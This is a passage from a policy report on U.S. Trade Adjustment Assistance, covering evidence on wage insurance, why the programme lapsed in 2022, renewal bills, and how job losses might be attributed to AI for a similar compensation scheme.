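The two years began when the worker started a new job or when unemployment insurance ran out, whichever came first. If the machinist used up 26 weeks of insurance and then needed another six months to find the job, he or she would have only 18 months of payments left, worth $9,000.

The payment gave people two reasons to return to work sooner. It temporarily made a $38,000 offer worth $44,000, so a worker might accept a job that would otherwise have paid too little. Workers also had more reason to search hard, because a typical offer was worth more. The risk was that people would settle for bad jobs and still be in them when the payments stopped.

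Congress began with a pilot in 2002, which required workers to find a job within 26 weeks of the layoff. Few joined, with 2,349 signing up in 2005, according to the New York Sun's *Wages of Senator Schumer*. The permanent version, which started in 2009, dropped the deadline, and more than 30,000 people had received payments by 2021.

### Comparing workers on either side of 50

Hyman and colleagues compared everyone laid off just after turning 50 with everyone laid off somewhat younger, whether or not they received wage insurance. Comparing recipients with everyone else would have been misleading, because only people who find a new job at lower pay receive wage insurance. Both age groups could retrain and draw TAA's income support, but only the older group could choose wage insurance straight away. Workers couldn't choose their age at a mass layoff, so the two groups should otherwise have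 been much alike.

Disability insurance rules also become more lenient at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To measure that effect, the researchers looked at workers whose TAA petitions the Department of Labor had denied. These workers faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance. In total, the study covered 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms, using Census Bureau records from 24 states and the District of Columbia.

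The table gives the jump at age 50, two years after the layoff. The last column is the estimated effect of wage insurance.

| Outcome | Certified workers | Denied workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a job | +8.8 points | −7.7 points | 16.5 points |
| Earnings as a share of old pay | +7.0 points | −7.1 points | 14.1 points |

Nearly half of the estimated effect comes from the 7.7-point drop in employment among denied workers at age 50, which is a large drop to attribute to disability rules. The researchers tested this explanation at age 55, when the disability rules loosen again but wage insurance does not change. Employment among certified workers fell at 55 by about as much as it had among denied workers at 50, which supports the correction. Without the correction, the estimated effect is 8.8 points, which is still large for a payment averaging $5,600.

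### Back at work sooner, for about the same pay

Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. The effect had faded to about zero by the end of the fourth year.

Over the four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more, not counting the payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630. That is a gain of 27 percent. The main estimate comes from firms where the researchers expected many people to use wage insurance. When they loosened or tightened that restriction, the gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000.

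About two-thirds of the gain, or $12,000, came from eligible workers spending nearly four months less out of work over the four years. Employed workers in the comparison group earned roughly $8,000 to $10,000 a quarter, so four extra months of work would be worth about $12,000.

The other $6,000 came from higher pay among people who had jobs, mostly in the fourth year. This part is less certain, because in their first full quarter back at work, eligible workers earned only $338 more than ineligible workers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

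Still, eligible workers were paid no less, which is surprising if wage insurance makes people less choosy. The likely explanation is that employers offer less to people who have been out of work for a long time. Eligible workers may have accepted offers they would otherwise have refused, but they also received better offers because they had been unemployed for less time.

Some early supporters also expected wage insurance to help people move into growing industries, where they could learn on the job while the payments made up for low starting pay. More than 60 percent of the workers changed industry within three years, but those with wage insurance were no more likely to do so than those without it.

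### Why this is not a clean win over retraining

Everyone in the main comparison had TAA, so the $18,260 is what the *option* of wage insurance added. It isn't comparable to the $50,000 that Hyman's earlier study found for TAA as a whole, because that study compared workers who had TAA with workers who had none.

A four-year follow-up is also too short to show the full benefit of retraining. Many of the younger workers spent the first two years in a classroom, earning little or nothing, and had only just begun to benefit from their courses when the follow-up ended.

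*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) is a smaller study that followed workers for longer, using records for 2,030 displaced workers in Virginia. Thirty percent of those aged 50 to 54 took wage insurance, compared with 5 percent of those aged 45 to 49. Most of the younger group used TAA training instead. For about three years, the older workers were more likely to have a job. After that, they were equally or slightly less likely to be employed, and their earnings, as a share of their old pay, were consistently a little lower.

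Some of that late gap may be due to age and the disability rules, so the Virginia results are weak evidence that retraining helps workers more in the long run. They fit better with the two benefits leaving workers about equally well off. If so, wage insurance has the advantage on cost, since an average TAA course cost about $15,000 before any income support.

### Did it pay for itself?

Hyman and colleagues estimate that wage insurance saved the government $10,818 per eligible worker by lowering unemployment benefits and raising income tax revenue. They put the cost per eligible worker at about $2,970 in payments and $149 in administration, for a net saving of roughly $7,700. The program would still have covered its costs if every eligible worker had collected the full $10,000.

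More than half of the saving came from unemployment benefits, which lasted unusually long under TAA. A worker who returned to work early might have saved the government many months of income support. An ordinary state programme stops at 26 weeks, so there would be less to save. But income tax alone, at the study's rate of 19.3 percent, would bring in about $3,500 on the extra $18,260 in earnings, slightly more than the $3,119 cost. So a similar scheme without TAA's long benefits might roughly break even if it raised earnings by as much.

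### Canada's less encouraging trial

In the mid-1990s Canada tested wage insurance in an experiment with 8,144 displaced workers. Researchers chose half of them by lottery and offered them 75 percent of the gap between their old and new pay, up to $250 a week. Those workers had 26 weeks to find a full-time job, and the payments could run until two years after the offer (Voyer 2010, *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project*).

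The offer raised full-time employment by 4.4 percentage points during the 26 weeks. But 15 months after it began, average earnings were 4.6 percent lower than in the control group, and time on unemployment benefits had hardly changed. The government lost a net C$1,340 for each person offered the supplement.

Only two in ten received a payment, mainly because six in ten did not find a job by the deadline. Hyman and colleagues think this deadline helps explain the difference from TAA, where over 30 percent of eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks. They say a similar obstacle limited a German scheme for workers over 50, which required people to apply before starting their new job. Few took part, and the estimates of its effect were too imprecise to support firm conclusions.

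Earnings may have fallen in Canada because of the higher subsidy rate, which is a more plausible cause than the deadline. When the subsidy covers 75 percent of the gap, a worker who holds out for a job paying $1,000 more gains only $250, compared with $500 under TAA. In focus groups, workers said the offer had led them to consider entry-level jobs but had not made them search harder.

The comparison groups also differed. Those in the Canadian trial were ordinary unemployed people, while many of the younger workers in the TAA comparison group were in full-time training. Part of TAA's result may come from giving people an alternative to a long course. The Canadian trial had the stronger method because it offered wage insurance at random, and its results are a good reason not to expect every version of wage insurance to work as well as TAA's.

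### Who gains, and who gets nothing

Unions have long worried that wage insurance would steer people away from training and into worse jobs. The New York Sun reported that the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, raised this concern in 2007. Eisenbrey (2007), of the Economic Policy Institute, called wage insurance "bad policy and bad politics" and argued that covering half of a pay cut for two years would do little to relieve workers' anxiety.

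Wage insurance could also end up subsidizing low-wage employers. If a firm cuts its offer to the machinist from $38,000 to $36,000, the subsidy rises by $1,000 a year, so the machinist bears only half of the cut until the subsidy reaches its cap. Firms had little chance to exploit this under TAA because state agencies paid workers directly, employers generally didn't know who qualified, and fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible. Employers would notice a national scheme for AI much more easily. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, warns that they might then lower their offers, which would reduce the benefit to workers.

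Wage insurance also does nothing for people who can't find a job. About one in five workers in the TAA comparison group found no job within four years, and wage insurance made no measurable difference to that share. Wage insurance would be a poor main defence if AI left too few jobs for everyone who wanted one. NELP, a workers' rights group, wrote in *Is Wage Insurance a Worthwhile Option for Displaced Workers?* that it still had some of its earlier concerns about wage insurance but was glad that a federal proposal would not replace existing income support or programmes for displaced workers.

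The results are also weak evidence about younger workers. Workers near 50 have perhaps 15 years left to use a new skill, while a 28-year-old has nearly 40 and may lose more by skipping a course. But younger workers might use the payments to start again in a new industry, as the early supporters hoped. Wage insurance can't help graduates who can't get a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure.

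TAA's limits would exclude many of the professionals whose work AI can now do:

| Old pay | New pay | Pay lost over two years | Total payment | Share of loss replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $34,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | 50% |
| $50,000 | $38,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 | 42% |
| $110,000 | $50,000 | $120,000 | $10,000 | 8% |
| $110,000 | $70,000 | $80,000 | $0 | 0% |

The programmer in the last row loses $40,000 a year and gets no help. The one in the third row would lose the whole $10,000 benefit by taking a job at $51,000. A higher earnings limit would fix this, but it would give public money to people who still earn more than most workers.

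### Wage insurance for AI

Two proposals from 2026 would revive wage insurance. In *AI Disruption Plan*, written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Horwitz and Moller (2026) propose temporary federal payments for people over "a certain age" who have to take lower-paid work because of AI. Their example is a 56-year-old whose job has been automated. They don't specify the age, the share of lost wages the payments would replace, or a cap. They would pay for their wider plan by raising taxes on investment income.

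Anthropic proposes capped, time-limited, government-funded payments for workers who take lower-paid jobs after being displaced. In its outline, it doesn't mention a minimum age or a requirement to prove that AI caused the layoff, and it acknowledges that the Canadian and German results were less encouraging than the American ones. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) treats wage insurance as part of a broader rebuilding of the safety net, and argues that help for displaced workers must be far more effective than TAA was.

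Third Way's version would require someone to decide whether AI caused each pay cut, while a scheme for all displaced workers would avoid that question but cost more. Anthropic expects to phase out some of its early measures if demand for human work falls permanently. Wage insurance would be an obvious candidate, since it pays only people who have found another job.

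## Why did the programme lapse, and did it buy political support for trade?

TAA closed because the law that renewed it in 2015 also set an end date, and Congress never passed another renewal. Until then, supporters had often won its renewal by refusing to vote for a trade bill without it. After 2015 there were few trade bills to bargain over. TAA probably helped several of the earlier bills pass Congress, but it seems to have had little effect on ordinary voters.

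### From the 1962 bargain to the 1981 cuts

TAA was the most controversial part of Kennedy's trade bill, according to Hornbeck. Republicans and some conservative Democrats in the House objected to special treatment for workers hurt by tariff cuts and wanted to vote on the assistance separately. The House instead debated the bill under a rule that allowed no amendments, so members had to accept or reject the tariff cuts and the assistance together. Most House Republicans voted against the bill, but it passed.

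Union support didn't last. By 1971 TAA had helped very few workers, and the United States was running its first trade deficit since 1888. The next year, AFL-CIO leaders told a House subcommittee that they opposed both TAA and freer trade. Unions began calling the programme "burial insurance", as Equitable Growth reports, because it offered workers a little money after they lost their jobs but did nothing to save those jobs.

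President Nixon's draft of the 1974 trade bill would have greatly weakened TAA, but Congress instead raised the benefits and loosened the test for whether trade had caused a job loss. The same act set up "fast track", a procedure under which Congress votes yes or no on a trade agreement the president has negotiated, without amending it. Presidents had to ask Congress to renew this power, later called trade promotion authority, and each request gave TAA's supporters a chance to bargain.

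The 1974 act also gave TAA an expiry date, which the 1962 act had not, and this put the programme at risk in years when Congress had no trade bill to pass. Layoffs in the car industry had made TAA very expensive by 1981, and Congress cut $2.6 billion from it in a budget bill. Opponents cited a GAO report that questioned whether TAA helped workers adjust or simply paid them more benefits. By 1983 the Reagan administration openly wanted to end the programme. Congress extended TAA twice in late 1985, for a few weeks each time. It then lapsed for three months before Congress renewed it in a smaller form until 1991.

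Far fewer workers applied during these years. One expert quoted by Equitable Growth suspected a "widespread misapprehension that the program was abolished".

### Votes for trade bills in return for TAA

In 2002 President George W. Bush wanted trade promotion authority, which had expired years earlier. Democrats would not agree unless Congress also renewed TAA, which had lapsed the previous autumn. The final act included both and passed the House by 215 votes to 212. TAA plausibly made the difference in such a close vote, though other concessions in the bill could have done so too.

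The next bargain took much longer. In 2007 Republicans wanted to tie TAA's renewal to pending trade agreements with Colombia, Panama and South Korea, while Democrats wanted to renew it separately. The House passed the Democrats' version that October, but the Senate never took it up. The programme's authorisation expired on 31 December, and for more than a year Congress kept TAA open only by continuing to fund it. A revised version of the Democrats' plan became law in February 2009 as part of the economic stimulus act rather than a trade bill.

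Congress had still not approved the three trade agreements when that expansion lapsed in 2011. By then the two sides trusted each other so little that the order of the votes mattered. Under fast-track rules, Congress had to vote on the agreements once the president had submitted them, but nothing guaranteed a vote on TAA. If the agreements passed first, Democrats would have nothing left to bargain with. The Senate therefore added TAA to a minor bill on trade preferences and passed the bill in September, by 70 votes to 27. On 12 October the House approved the three agreements and then, the same day, TAA by 307 to 122.

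Congress made a similar deal in 2015. It passed a bill renewing TAA in conjunction with another giving President Obama trade promotion authority, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### How the 2015 law closed the programme

The 2015 law kept the full programme open until 30 June 2021. For the next year, new petitions were judged under narrower rules, largely those of 2002. From 1 July 2022, the Department of Labor could no longer investigate petitions or certify new groups of workers.

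The 2011 law contained a similar clause, but Congress delayed the phase-out planned for January 2015 and restored the full programme that June, according to the Congressional Research Service. Supporters could reasonably have expected another late renewal.

Service workers made up about 30 percent of the people certified in fiscal year 2020, but they lost their eligibility in 2021. The U.S. Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025) puts the number who became ineligible at more than 40,000, including workers who would have qualified through International Trade Commission findings. Another 23,000 or so production workers lost eligibility because their jobs had gone to countries without a U.S. free-trade agreement, such as China. States had to run several versions of TAA at once because workers kept the rules in force when their group filed its petition.

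The closure in 2022 also hurt some workers who had already been certified. The Department often certified a group before the layoffs happened, and workers whose jobs ended after 30 June 2022 could not use the certification. The Department's examples include about 1,925 workers at Electrolux in Tennessee and 1,400 at Fiat Chrysler in Illinois.

Spending had been falling for years before the programme closed. The figures below come from the U.S. Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. All except the 2027 request are net of the automatic cuts that apply to many federal programmes.

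| Fiscal year | Appropriation |
|---|---|
| 2017 | $790 million |
| 2019 | $741 million |
| 2021 | $597 million |
| 2023 | $466 million |
| 2024 | $29 million |
| 2025 | $32 million |
| 2026 | $47 million |
| 2027 (request) | $29 million |

Less than half of the 2025 money reached the states. The Department sent them $14.4 million, of which just $23,300 was for wage insurance.

The government can't stop paying altogether, because certified workers keep a lifetime right to training. The Department gives the example of 1,200 people who lost their jobs when a U.S. Steel facility closed in 2016 and can still ask for training. Nobody knows when eligible workers will ask, so most of the 2027 money would keep staff and services available at job centres. The Department would prefer to serve these workers through the ordinary workforce system, without a separate process for people who lost their jobs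 to trade.

### The petitions nobody can decide

Workers kept filing petitions after the programme closed. According to U.S. Department of Labor records, 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were undecided on 3 March 2025. Only 28 of those petitions dated from before the closure.

The Department stopped its monthly updates of this count after 3 March, according to *Sánchez offers amendment to help workers displaced by Trump’s chaotic trade policies* (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025). Sánchez, a California Democrat, leads her party on the House trade subcommittee. Her office's *Sánchez introduces bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, help displaced workers* (2026) put the figure at "nearly 200,000", which may be the old count rounded up. The Department shut its online filing system in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Labor's notice says that the Department may not accept new petitions,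 but also lists two fax numbers and an email address for sending them.

The 192,296 figure adds up the petitioners' own estimates, and no investigator has checked whether these workers lost their jobs because of trade, so it isn't a count of the people TAA would have helped. The list includes 5,000 workers at CVS Health in Indiana, 3,933 at Tesla in California and 50 at Red Lobster restaurants in Georgia. Some groups seem to appear twice. For example, two petitions for 101 IBM workers in the same Georgia district arrived a week apart.

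In the mid-2000s the U.S. Department of Labor certified about two-thirds of the petitions it investigated. At that rate, around 128,000 of the waiting workers would qualify, though the share could easily be lower because the list includes so many shops and offices. But many workers with a good case must have decided not to apply to a closed programme. The Department said the closure would affect nearly 100,000 workers a year. That would come to more than 400,000 by the end of 2026.

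### The attempts to bring it back

The House voted twice to renew TAA until 2028, in November 2021 as part of President Biden's Build Back Better bill and in February 2022 as part of a bill on competition with China. The first bill became law without the renewal, and the Senate left it out of its version of the second. HuffPost reported in the summer of 2022 that the best remaining hope had been a bill to support American semiconductor makers, but that bill also went ahead without TAA.

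In May 2025 Sánchez tried to add a renewal to the Republican tax bill. The House Ways and Means Committee rejected her amendment by 24 votes to 19, on party lines.

Two renewal bills were still before Congress in late 2026. Senator Gary Peters introduced one of them, S. 1449, the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Reauthorization Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), in April 2025. It would reopen the programme until the end of 2031 under the rules of June 2021, and would require the Department to decide all waiting petitions and reconsider those it had denied since July 2021. BillTrack50 (2025) lists 14 sponsors, none of them Republican, and no action since the bill went to the Finance Committee on the day Peters introduced it.

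Sánchez's own bill, H.R. 7805, followed in March 2026. It has 29 sponsors, all Democrats, and LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) shows no action since its referral to committee.

H.R. 7805, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), would change the programme much more than S. 1449. It would let a single worker file a petition. It would also delete the word "importantly" from the causal test, so trade would only need to have contributed to the job losses. Workers could also qualify if their firm's exports had fallen, which would help people who lost their jobs because another country retaliated against American tariffs. The bill would repeal the clause that brought in the narrower rules in 2021.

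Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. A renewal should have a better chance in the next Congress, because Democrats won control in November. However, the Trump administration has proposed ending TAA, and the president could veto a renewal. Supporters might do better to attach it to a bill that the president needs, such as one to fund the government. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, and IFPTE, a union that supports H.R. 7805, expects the new Congress to settle full-year funding in early 2027.

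### Did TAA make voters more accepting of trade?

Compensation was supposed to reduce opposition to trade. In *Costly Jobs*, Margalit (2011) tested whether it did, using the 2004 presidential election. He measured where people had lost jobs to foreign competition from eight years of TAA petitions, which covered about 2.1 million workers. He then compared those losses with the change in President Bush's vote share in each county from 2000 to 2004.

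Bush lost more support where jobs were lost to foreign competition than where they were lost for other reasons, and offshoring hurt him most. He lost less support where the government had certified more of the affected workers for assistance. Margalit tested whether this pattern could have arisen because officials denied more petitions in Democratic areas, and rejected that explanation.

Trade-related job losses reduced Bush's national vote share by only about 0.2 percentage points, according to an excerpt from the study on the political science site Good Authority. That is roughly 240,000 of the 122 million votes cast, and Bush won by more than two points. Even if certifying every displaced worker had offset the whole loss, he would have gained only 0.2 points.

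Two later studies, both summarised by Equitable Growth, support the same conclusion. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Donald Trump, who campaigned against trade deals, won a modestly smaller share of the vote in counties with higher TAA approval rates, in both the Republican primary and the general election of 2016. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc studied 25 years of requests for tariff protection and found that counties where more TAA petitions had succeeded were less likely to produce such requests, whereas rejected petitions made no such difference.

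These findings are hard to interpret, because counties with high approval rates may differ in other ways. Officials were more likely to certify workers whose industry was plainly collapsing, and companies don't lobby for tariffs to protect factories they have already closed. County results also can't show how the displaced workers themselves voted.

Another possible explanation for Margalit's results is that being turned down made people angry. A worker who loses a job and is then told that trade wasn't to blame may resent the government more than if the programme had never existed. If that explains much of the pattern, a scheme for workers displaced by AI that invites many people to apply and rejects a large share of them could make the backlash worse.

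Many voters may not want compensation. In *Compensate the Losers?* (2023), Ilyana Kuziemko, Nicolas Longuet-Marx and Suresh Naidu used American opinion surveys going back to the 1940s. They found that less-educated people were more likely than graduates to favour policies that act directly on jobs and pay, such as job guarantees, higher minimum wages, stronger unions and protection from imports. Graduates leaned more towards taxes and benefits. The economists attribute about half of less-educated voters' move away from the Democratic Party since the 1970s to changing views of the parties' economic policies. They weren't studying TAA, but their results fit the unions' complaint about burial insurance. The unions wanted to keep the jobs, so larger payments wouldn't have answered that complaint.

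TAA seems to have won more support for trade in Congress than among voters. Members of both parties behaved as if it mattered, most obviously in 2011, when they arranged the sequence of votes around it. Nobody can say how many of them would have voted for the trade bills without it.

### Why nobody saved it

Unfavourable evaluations don't explain when the programme lapsed. Congress renewed it in 2015, three years after a discouraging evaluation, and later let it lapse even though Hyman had published much more favourable results in 2018. But unfavourable evaluations gave opponents something to quote, as in 1981, and may have discouraged Republicans from defending the programme.

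Union distrust mattered less directly. Unions wanted TAA renewed, and the AFL-CIO, the United Steelworkers and the United Auto Workers are among those that have endorsed H.R. 7805. But Equitable Growth says organised labour had long treated the programme as less important than resisting tariff cuts. In 2022 the Steelworkers' president supported the semiconductor bill, even though it left out TAA, because it would bring jobs and research. That was sensible for a union whose members needed jobs, but it left TAA without an ally willing to delay a bill to get the programme renewed.

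The people who used TAA had little political power of their own. About 23,400 took part in fiscal year 2020, about 54 for each seat in the House of Representatives. Many had lost the workplace, and often the union, through which they might have organised. When Sánchez proposed her amendment in 2025, she read out how many people were waiting in the districts of Republicans on the committee. The numbers ranged from 35 to 2,442, and no Republican voted for the amendment.

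The end of new trade deals best explains why TAA lapsed when it did. LeClercq (2026), in *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy*, writes that President Trump used trade promotion authority only once, for the agreement with Mexico and Canada, and that President Biden never used it and let it lapse. LeClercq, who worked on trade policy in the first Trump administration, says both presidents relied on old tariff laws instead. A president who raises tariffs under an existing law doesn't need votes from Congress, so has no reason to offer TAA in return. Congress has still passed some trade measures. It extended preferences for African and Haitian goods in September 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) reported, but in a bill to keep the government funded, which members had other reasons to support.

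This can't be the whole explanation, because Congress had renewed TAA through budget bills in 1986 and 1993 and through the stimulus act in 2009. Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2021 and 2022, and could have attached a renewal to one of several large bills. TAA still had plenty of supporters, but apparently few would have blocked one of those bills to save it. Because TAA had an expiry date, its opponents only had to wait for it to lapse.

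An AI programme could end up in the same position. Suppose Congress offers help for displaced workers in order to pass a law that AI companies want, such as one that overrides state regulation. Once the law passes, the companies have what they wanted, and the workers have nothing left to offer in exchange for renewing their programme. For this reason, Equitable Growth argues that Congress should treat help for displaced workers as a goal in itself. That is good advice, though TAA might never have existed without the 1962 bargain.

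### Unemployment insurance lasted

Unemployment insurance dates from 1935 and has never depended on a trade bill. The basic programme has no expiry date, so it continues if Congress does nothing. Because it isn't limited to one cause of job loss, nearly every voter with a job has some stake in it. Employers pay for it through payroll taxes, whereas TAA relied on general federal revenue after the government failed to implement a trust fund that Congress created for it in 1974.

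One comparison cannot show which of these differences matters most. The expiry date is the easiest to change, but a permanent programme can still end up helping few workers if Congress cuts its funding or officials refuse most applicants. TAA had no expiry date in the 1960s, yet it helped nobody for most of that decade.

Unemployment insurance has lasted, but it has not always been generous. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which Senator Ron Wyden and three colleagues proposed in October 2026, would set a national minimum of 26 weeks of benefits, more than some states now pay. It would also create "transition wages" for people who retrain and an allowance for jobseekers. Three of its four sponsors, Wyden, Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, are sponsors of S. 1449 too, so they are trying both to reopen TAA and to improve support for unemployed people in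 general.

Under federal law, employers get a large credit against a federal payroll tax if their state runs an approved unemployment insurance system, so a state that dropped out would raise taxes on its own businesses. The same credit now keeps what remains of TAA in place. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, a state must operate TAA for its employers to get the credit, even in a year when no workers take part.

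## Can a job loss be attributed to AI?

An investigator with access to a firm's records could often establish that AI was an important cause of a round of layoffs. Estimating the share of the layoffs AI caused is much harder, because the answer can depend on the order in which the investigator counts the causes. And when a firm uses AI to avoid hiring people, there are no laid-off workers to petition for assistance.

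### Evidence for trade and for AI

TAA's investigators could check an employer's account against customs statistics and its customers' purchases. AI use doesn't appear in customs statistics, and a firm's customers may never notice it. A firm can start using AI by switching on a feature in software it already pays for.

| What an investigator needs to know | Trade | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Has the suspected cause grown? | Customs statistics | Surveys of firms, and this firm's contracts and software logs |
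| Did it take work from these people? | Customers' purchases from foreign suppliers | Mostly the firm's own records of workload and staffing |
| Has the firm's business shrunk? | Yes, in any successful petition about imports | Not necessarily |
| Who could contradict the employer? | Its customers | Its software supplier and its staff |

If Congress copied TAA's import test, the requirement that the employer's business be shrinking would exclude many AI cases. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, points to computer programming, where employment has turned down over the past two years in France and the United States. The industry's value added, roughly what it earns after paying its suppliers, has been rising. Programmers laid off by a growing firm would fail the test, like the furniture workers whose employer bought computer-controlled saws.

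Knowing that a firm uses AI would not help much in deciding whether AI caused a job loss there. In an early 2026 Banque de France survey of firms with at least 20 employees, two-thirds used generative AI, but only 31 percent of those said it had already made them more productive (Genre and Parpais 2026). So only about one firm in five reported a gain, and even a gain doesn't mean that anyone lost a job.

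The software supplier's records are the closest equivalent to customs records of imports. Its invoices show how much AI the firm bought, and its logs may show how many customer conversations the system handled. An investigator could subpoena both, but neither would show how many people the firm would have employed without the software.

Some AI cases would be more like trade cases. If a translation agency loses its main clients because they now use AI, an investigator could ask those clients whether they had switched, as TAA's investigators asked retail chains where they bought their furniture. People who work for contractors might therefore find it easier to prove their case than people whose own employer installed the system.

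### One firm, 250 jobs

Suppose a company employs 1,000 people to answer customers' calls. Within a few months, the number of calls falls by 10 percent, and the company installs an AI system that handles 10 percent of the remaining calls without a person. It also moves 60 jobs to the Philippines. If the company needs staff in proportion to the calls they answer, the number left is:

1,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 − 60 = 750

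If an investigator divides the 250 lost jobs among their causes by taking one cause at a time, the result depends on which cause comes first.

| Cause | Jobs lost, counting demand first | Jobs lost, counting AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in demand | 100 | 90 |
| AI | 90 | 100 |
| Work moved abroad | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 250 | 250 |

Both columns describe the same company and differ only in the cause given for the loss of ten jobs. Customers stopped making the calls that had accounted for those jobs, and AI would have handled the calls if customers had still made them. Either change alone would have eliminated the jobs, so the investigator will attribute the loss to whichever one they count first.

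Another method is to estimate how many jobs the company would have cut without AI. It would have cut 160, so 90 of the cuts are attributed to AI. But it would also have cut 160 if demand had held up, so another 90 are attributed to the fall in demand, which leaves ten attributed to neither. Splitting those ten equally attributes 95 to each cause. AI is therefore the largest cause, the second largest or tied for first, depending on the method.

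The gap is small here only because both changes are small. If demand had halved and AI had then handled half of the remaining calls, AI would account for 250 of the lost jobs when counted after the drop in demand and 500 when counted before it.

The Department of Labor could deal with this by choosing and publishing one method. For a compensation scheme, the most natural method is probably to estimate how many jobs would still exist without AI. Using one method would make the arithmetic consistent, but the method would still be a convention, and workers just short of a threshold would have good reason to argue for a different one.

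### What the legal tests would decide

How much the ten jobs matter depends on how the law words its test of causation. Three of the four tests below come from TAA's history. The fourth comes from a Senate bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would use it to decide what employers must disclose, not who gets benefits.

| Test | What AI would have to show | AI at 90 jobs | AI at 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
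| "Major cause" (1962) | More than all other causes combined, so over 125 jobs | Fails | Fails |
| At least as important as any other cause (voted in 1981) | No other cause is larger | Fails | Passes |
| "Contributed importantly" (1974) | An important cause, with no minimum share | Passes | Passes |
| "Substantial factor" (PREPARE Act) | The Department would issue guidance | Probably passes | Probably passes |

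The 1981 wording would be the worst of these for AI, because all 250 people would get help or be refused according to which column the investigator happened to use. Under "major cause", the answer in this example is clearly no for every cause, since none reaches 125. With the larger changes, where AI accounts for either 250 or 500 of 750 lost jobs, the result of that test would also depend on the order.

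Under a "contributed importantly" standard, officials wouldn't need to rank the causes of a job loss. Causes that account for 36 percent and 40 percent are both plainly important, though officials could still disagree about one that accounts for 5 or 10 percent.

The 60 jobs that moved abroad, however, are 24 percent of the total, so under TAA's broadest rules the whole group might have qualified because of trade. If an AI programme running alongside TAA also used a loose test, it could certify the same 250 people for a different reason. Both programmes would then be paying for the 100 or so jobs lost because fewer customers called.

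Certifying the group also avoids having to identify which 90 workers lost their jobs to AI. Nobody could do that, because the company may have chosen whom to lay off by length of service or managers' ratings.

### How much work did the AI really do?

The example assumes that AI handled exactly 10 percent of the remaining calls. In practice, an investigator would have to get that figure from the company's software, which might record a call as resolved when the customer gave up.

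If a third of those customers ring back and speak to a person, AI has removed only 6.7 percent of the work, or about 60 jobs instead of 90. The company has then cut 250 jobs but only 220 jobs' worth of work has gone, so the remaining staff have to work harder or customers wait longer.

A law could attribute the other 30 losses to AI because managers cut the jobs expecting the software to do the work, or it could decline to because the software isn't doing that work. TAA required more than an announcement that work would move abroad, and an AI scheme could similarly require the system to be in use before workers qualify. That would be easy to check, but it would exclude people whose employer cut their jobs before the system was in use, even if the managers had said in writing that AI was the reason.

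Many layoffs would be harder to analyse than this one, because calls are easy to count and each takes a person roughly the same time. A marketing department whose staff use AI to draft, research and edit has no comparable unit of work. If it shrinks from 20 people to 15 after a reorganisation, even its director may not know how many of the five jobs were lost because of AI.

### Jobs that nobody was offered

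The company could also have cut the 250 jobs without dismissing anyone. If a quarter of its staff normally leave each year, it only has to stop replacing them. Demand, AI and the move abroad would have had the same effect on the number of jobs, but there would be no layoff date and no group of laid-off workers to file a petition.

TAA could not help the people who would have filled those jobs. Its income support required recent work at the firm and eligibility for unemployment insurance, and a graduate looking for a first job usually has neither.

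Changing those rules wouldn't be enough, because the people who lost out can't be identified. If an accounting firm usually hires 40 trainees from 600 applicants and now hires 25 because of AI, fifteen people have lost a job they would have had. But even the firm's recruiters can't say who they are, because the firm never chose them. Every applicant's chance of being hired fell from about 7 percent to about 4 percent.

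This gap matters a great deal because most of the evidence of harm from AI so far concerns hiring.

### What the 2026 studies found about young workers

Three studies published between August and October 2026 compared young people in jobs that AI could do with young people in other jobs, and their findings conflict.

| Country and measure | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| United States: employment, ages 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
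| France: permanent hires, ages 21–29, November 2022 to March 2026 | −28% | −7.5% |
| Canada: monthly hiring rate, ages 15–29, mid-2022 to mid-2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

The American figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026), which used ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Younger workers' employment was at 89 percent of its starting level in the more exposed jobs and 110 percent in the others. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. The paper found no comparable gap among older workers and no widespread job losses across the economy.

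Brynjolfsson and colleagues also checked whether firms were dismissing more young people or hiring fewer. Departures had fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, which is the opposite of what a wave of layoffs would produce. The difference between the two groups came from hiring. They mention one study of California, however, that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

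*Generative AI*, a French study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published on the Banque de France's website in October, found the same combination. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, employers made about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year in exposed occupations. But young people in those occupations also left permanent jobs less often, with departures down 23 percent, compared with 6 percent in the least exposed occupations. Firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in overall employment.

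In Canada, by contrast, youth hiring fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI (about 18 percent) than in jobs where AI could replace people (about 6 percent), according to figures in CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures. Tahsin Mehdi, one of its economists, listed other things that happened at the same time, including American tariffs, changes in immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic.

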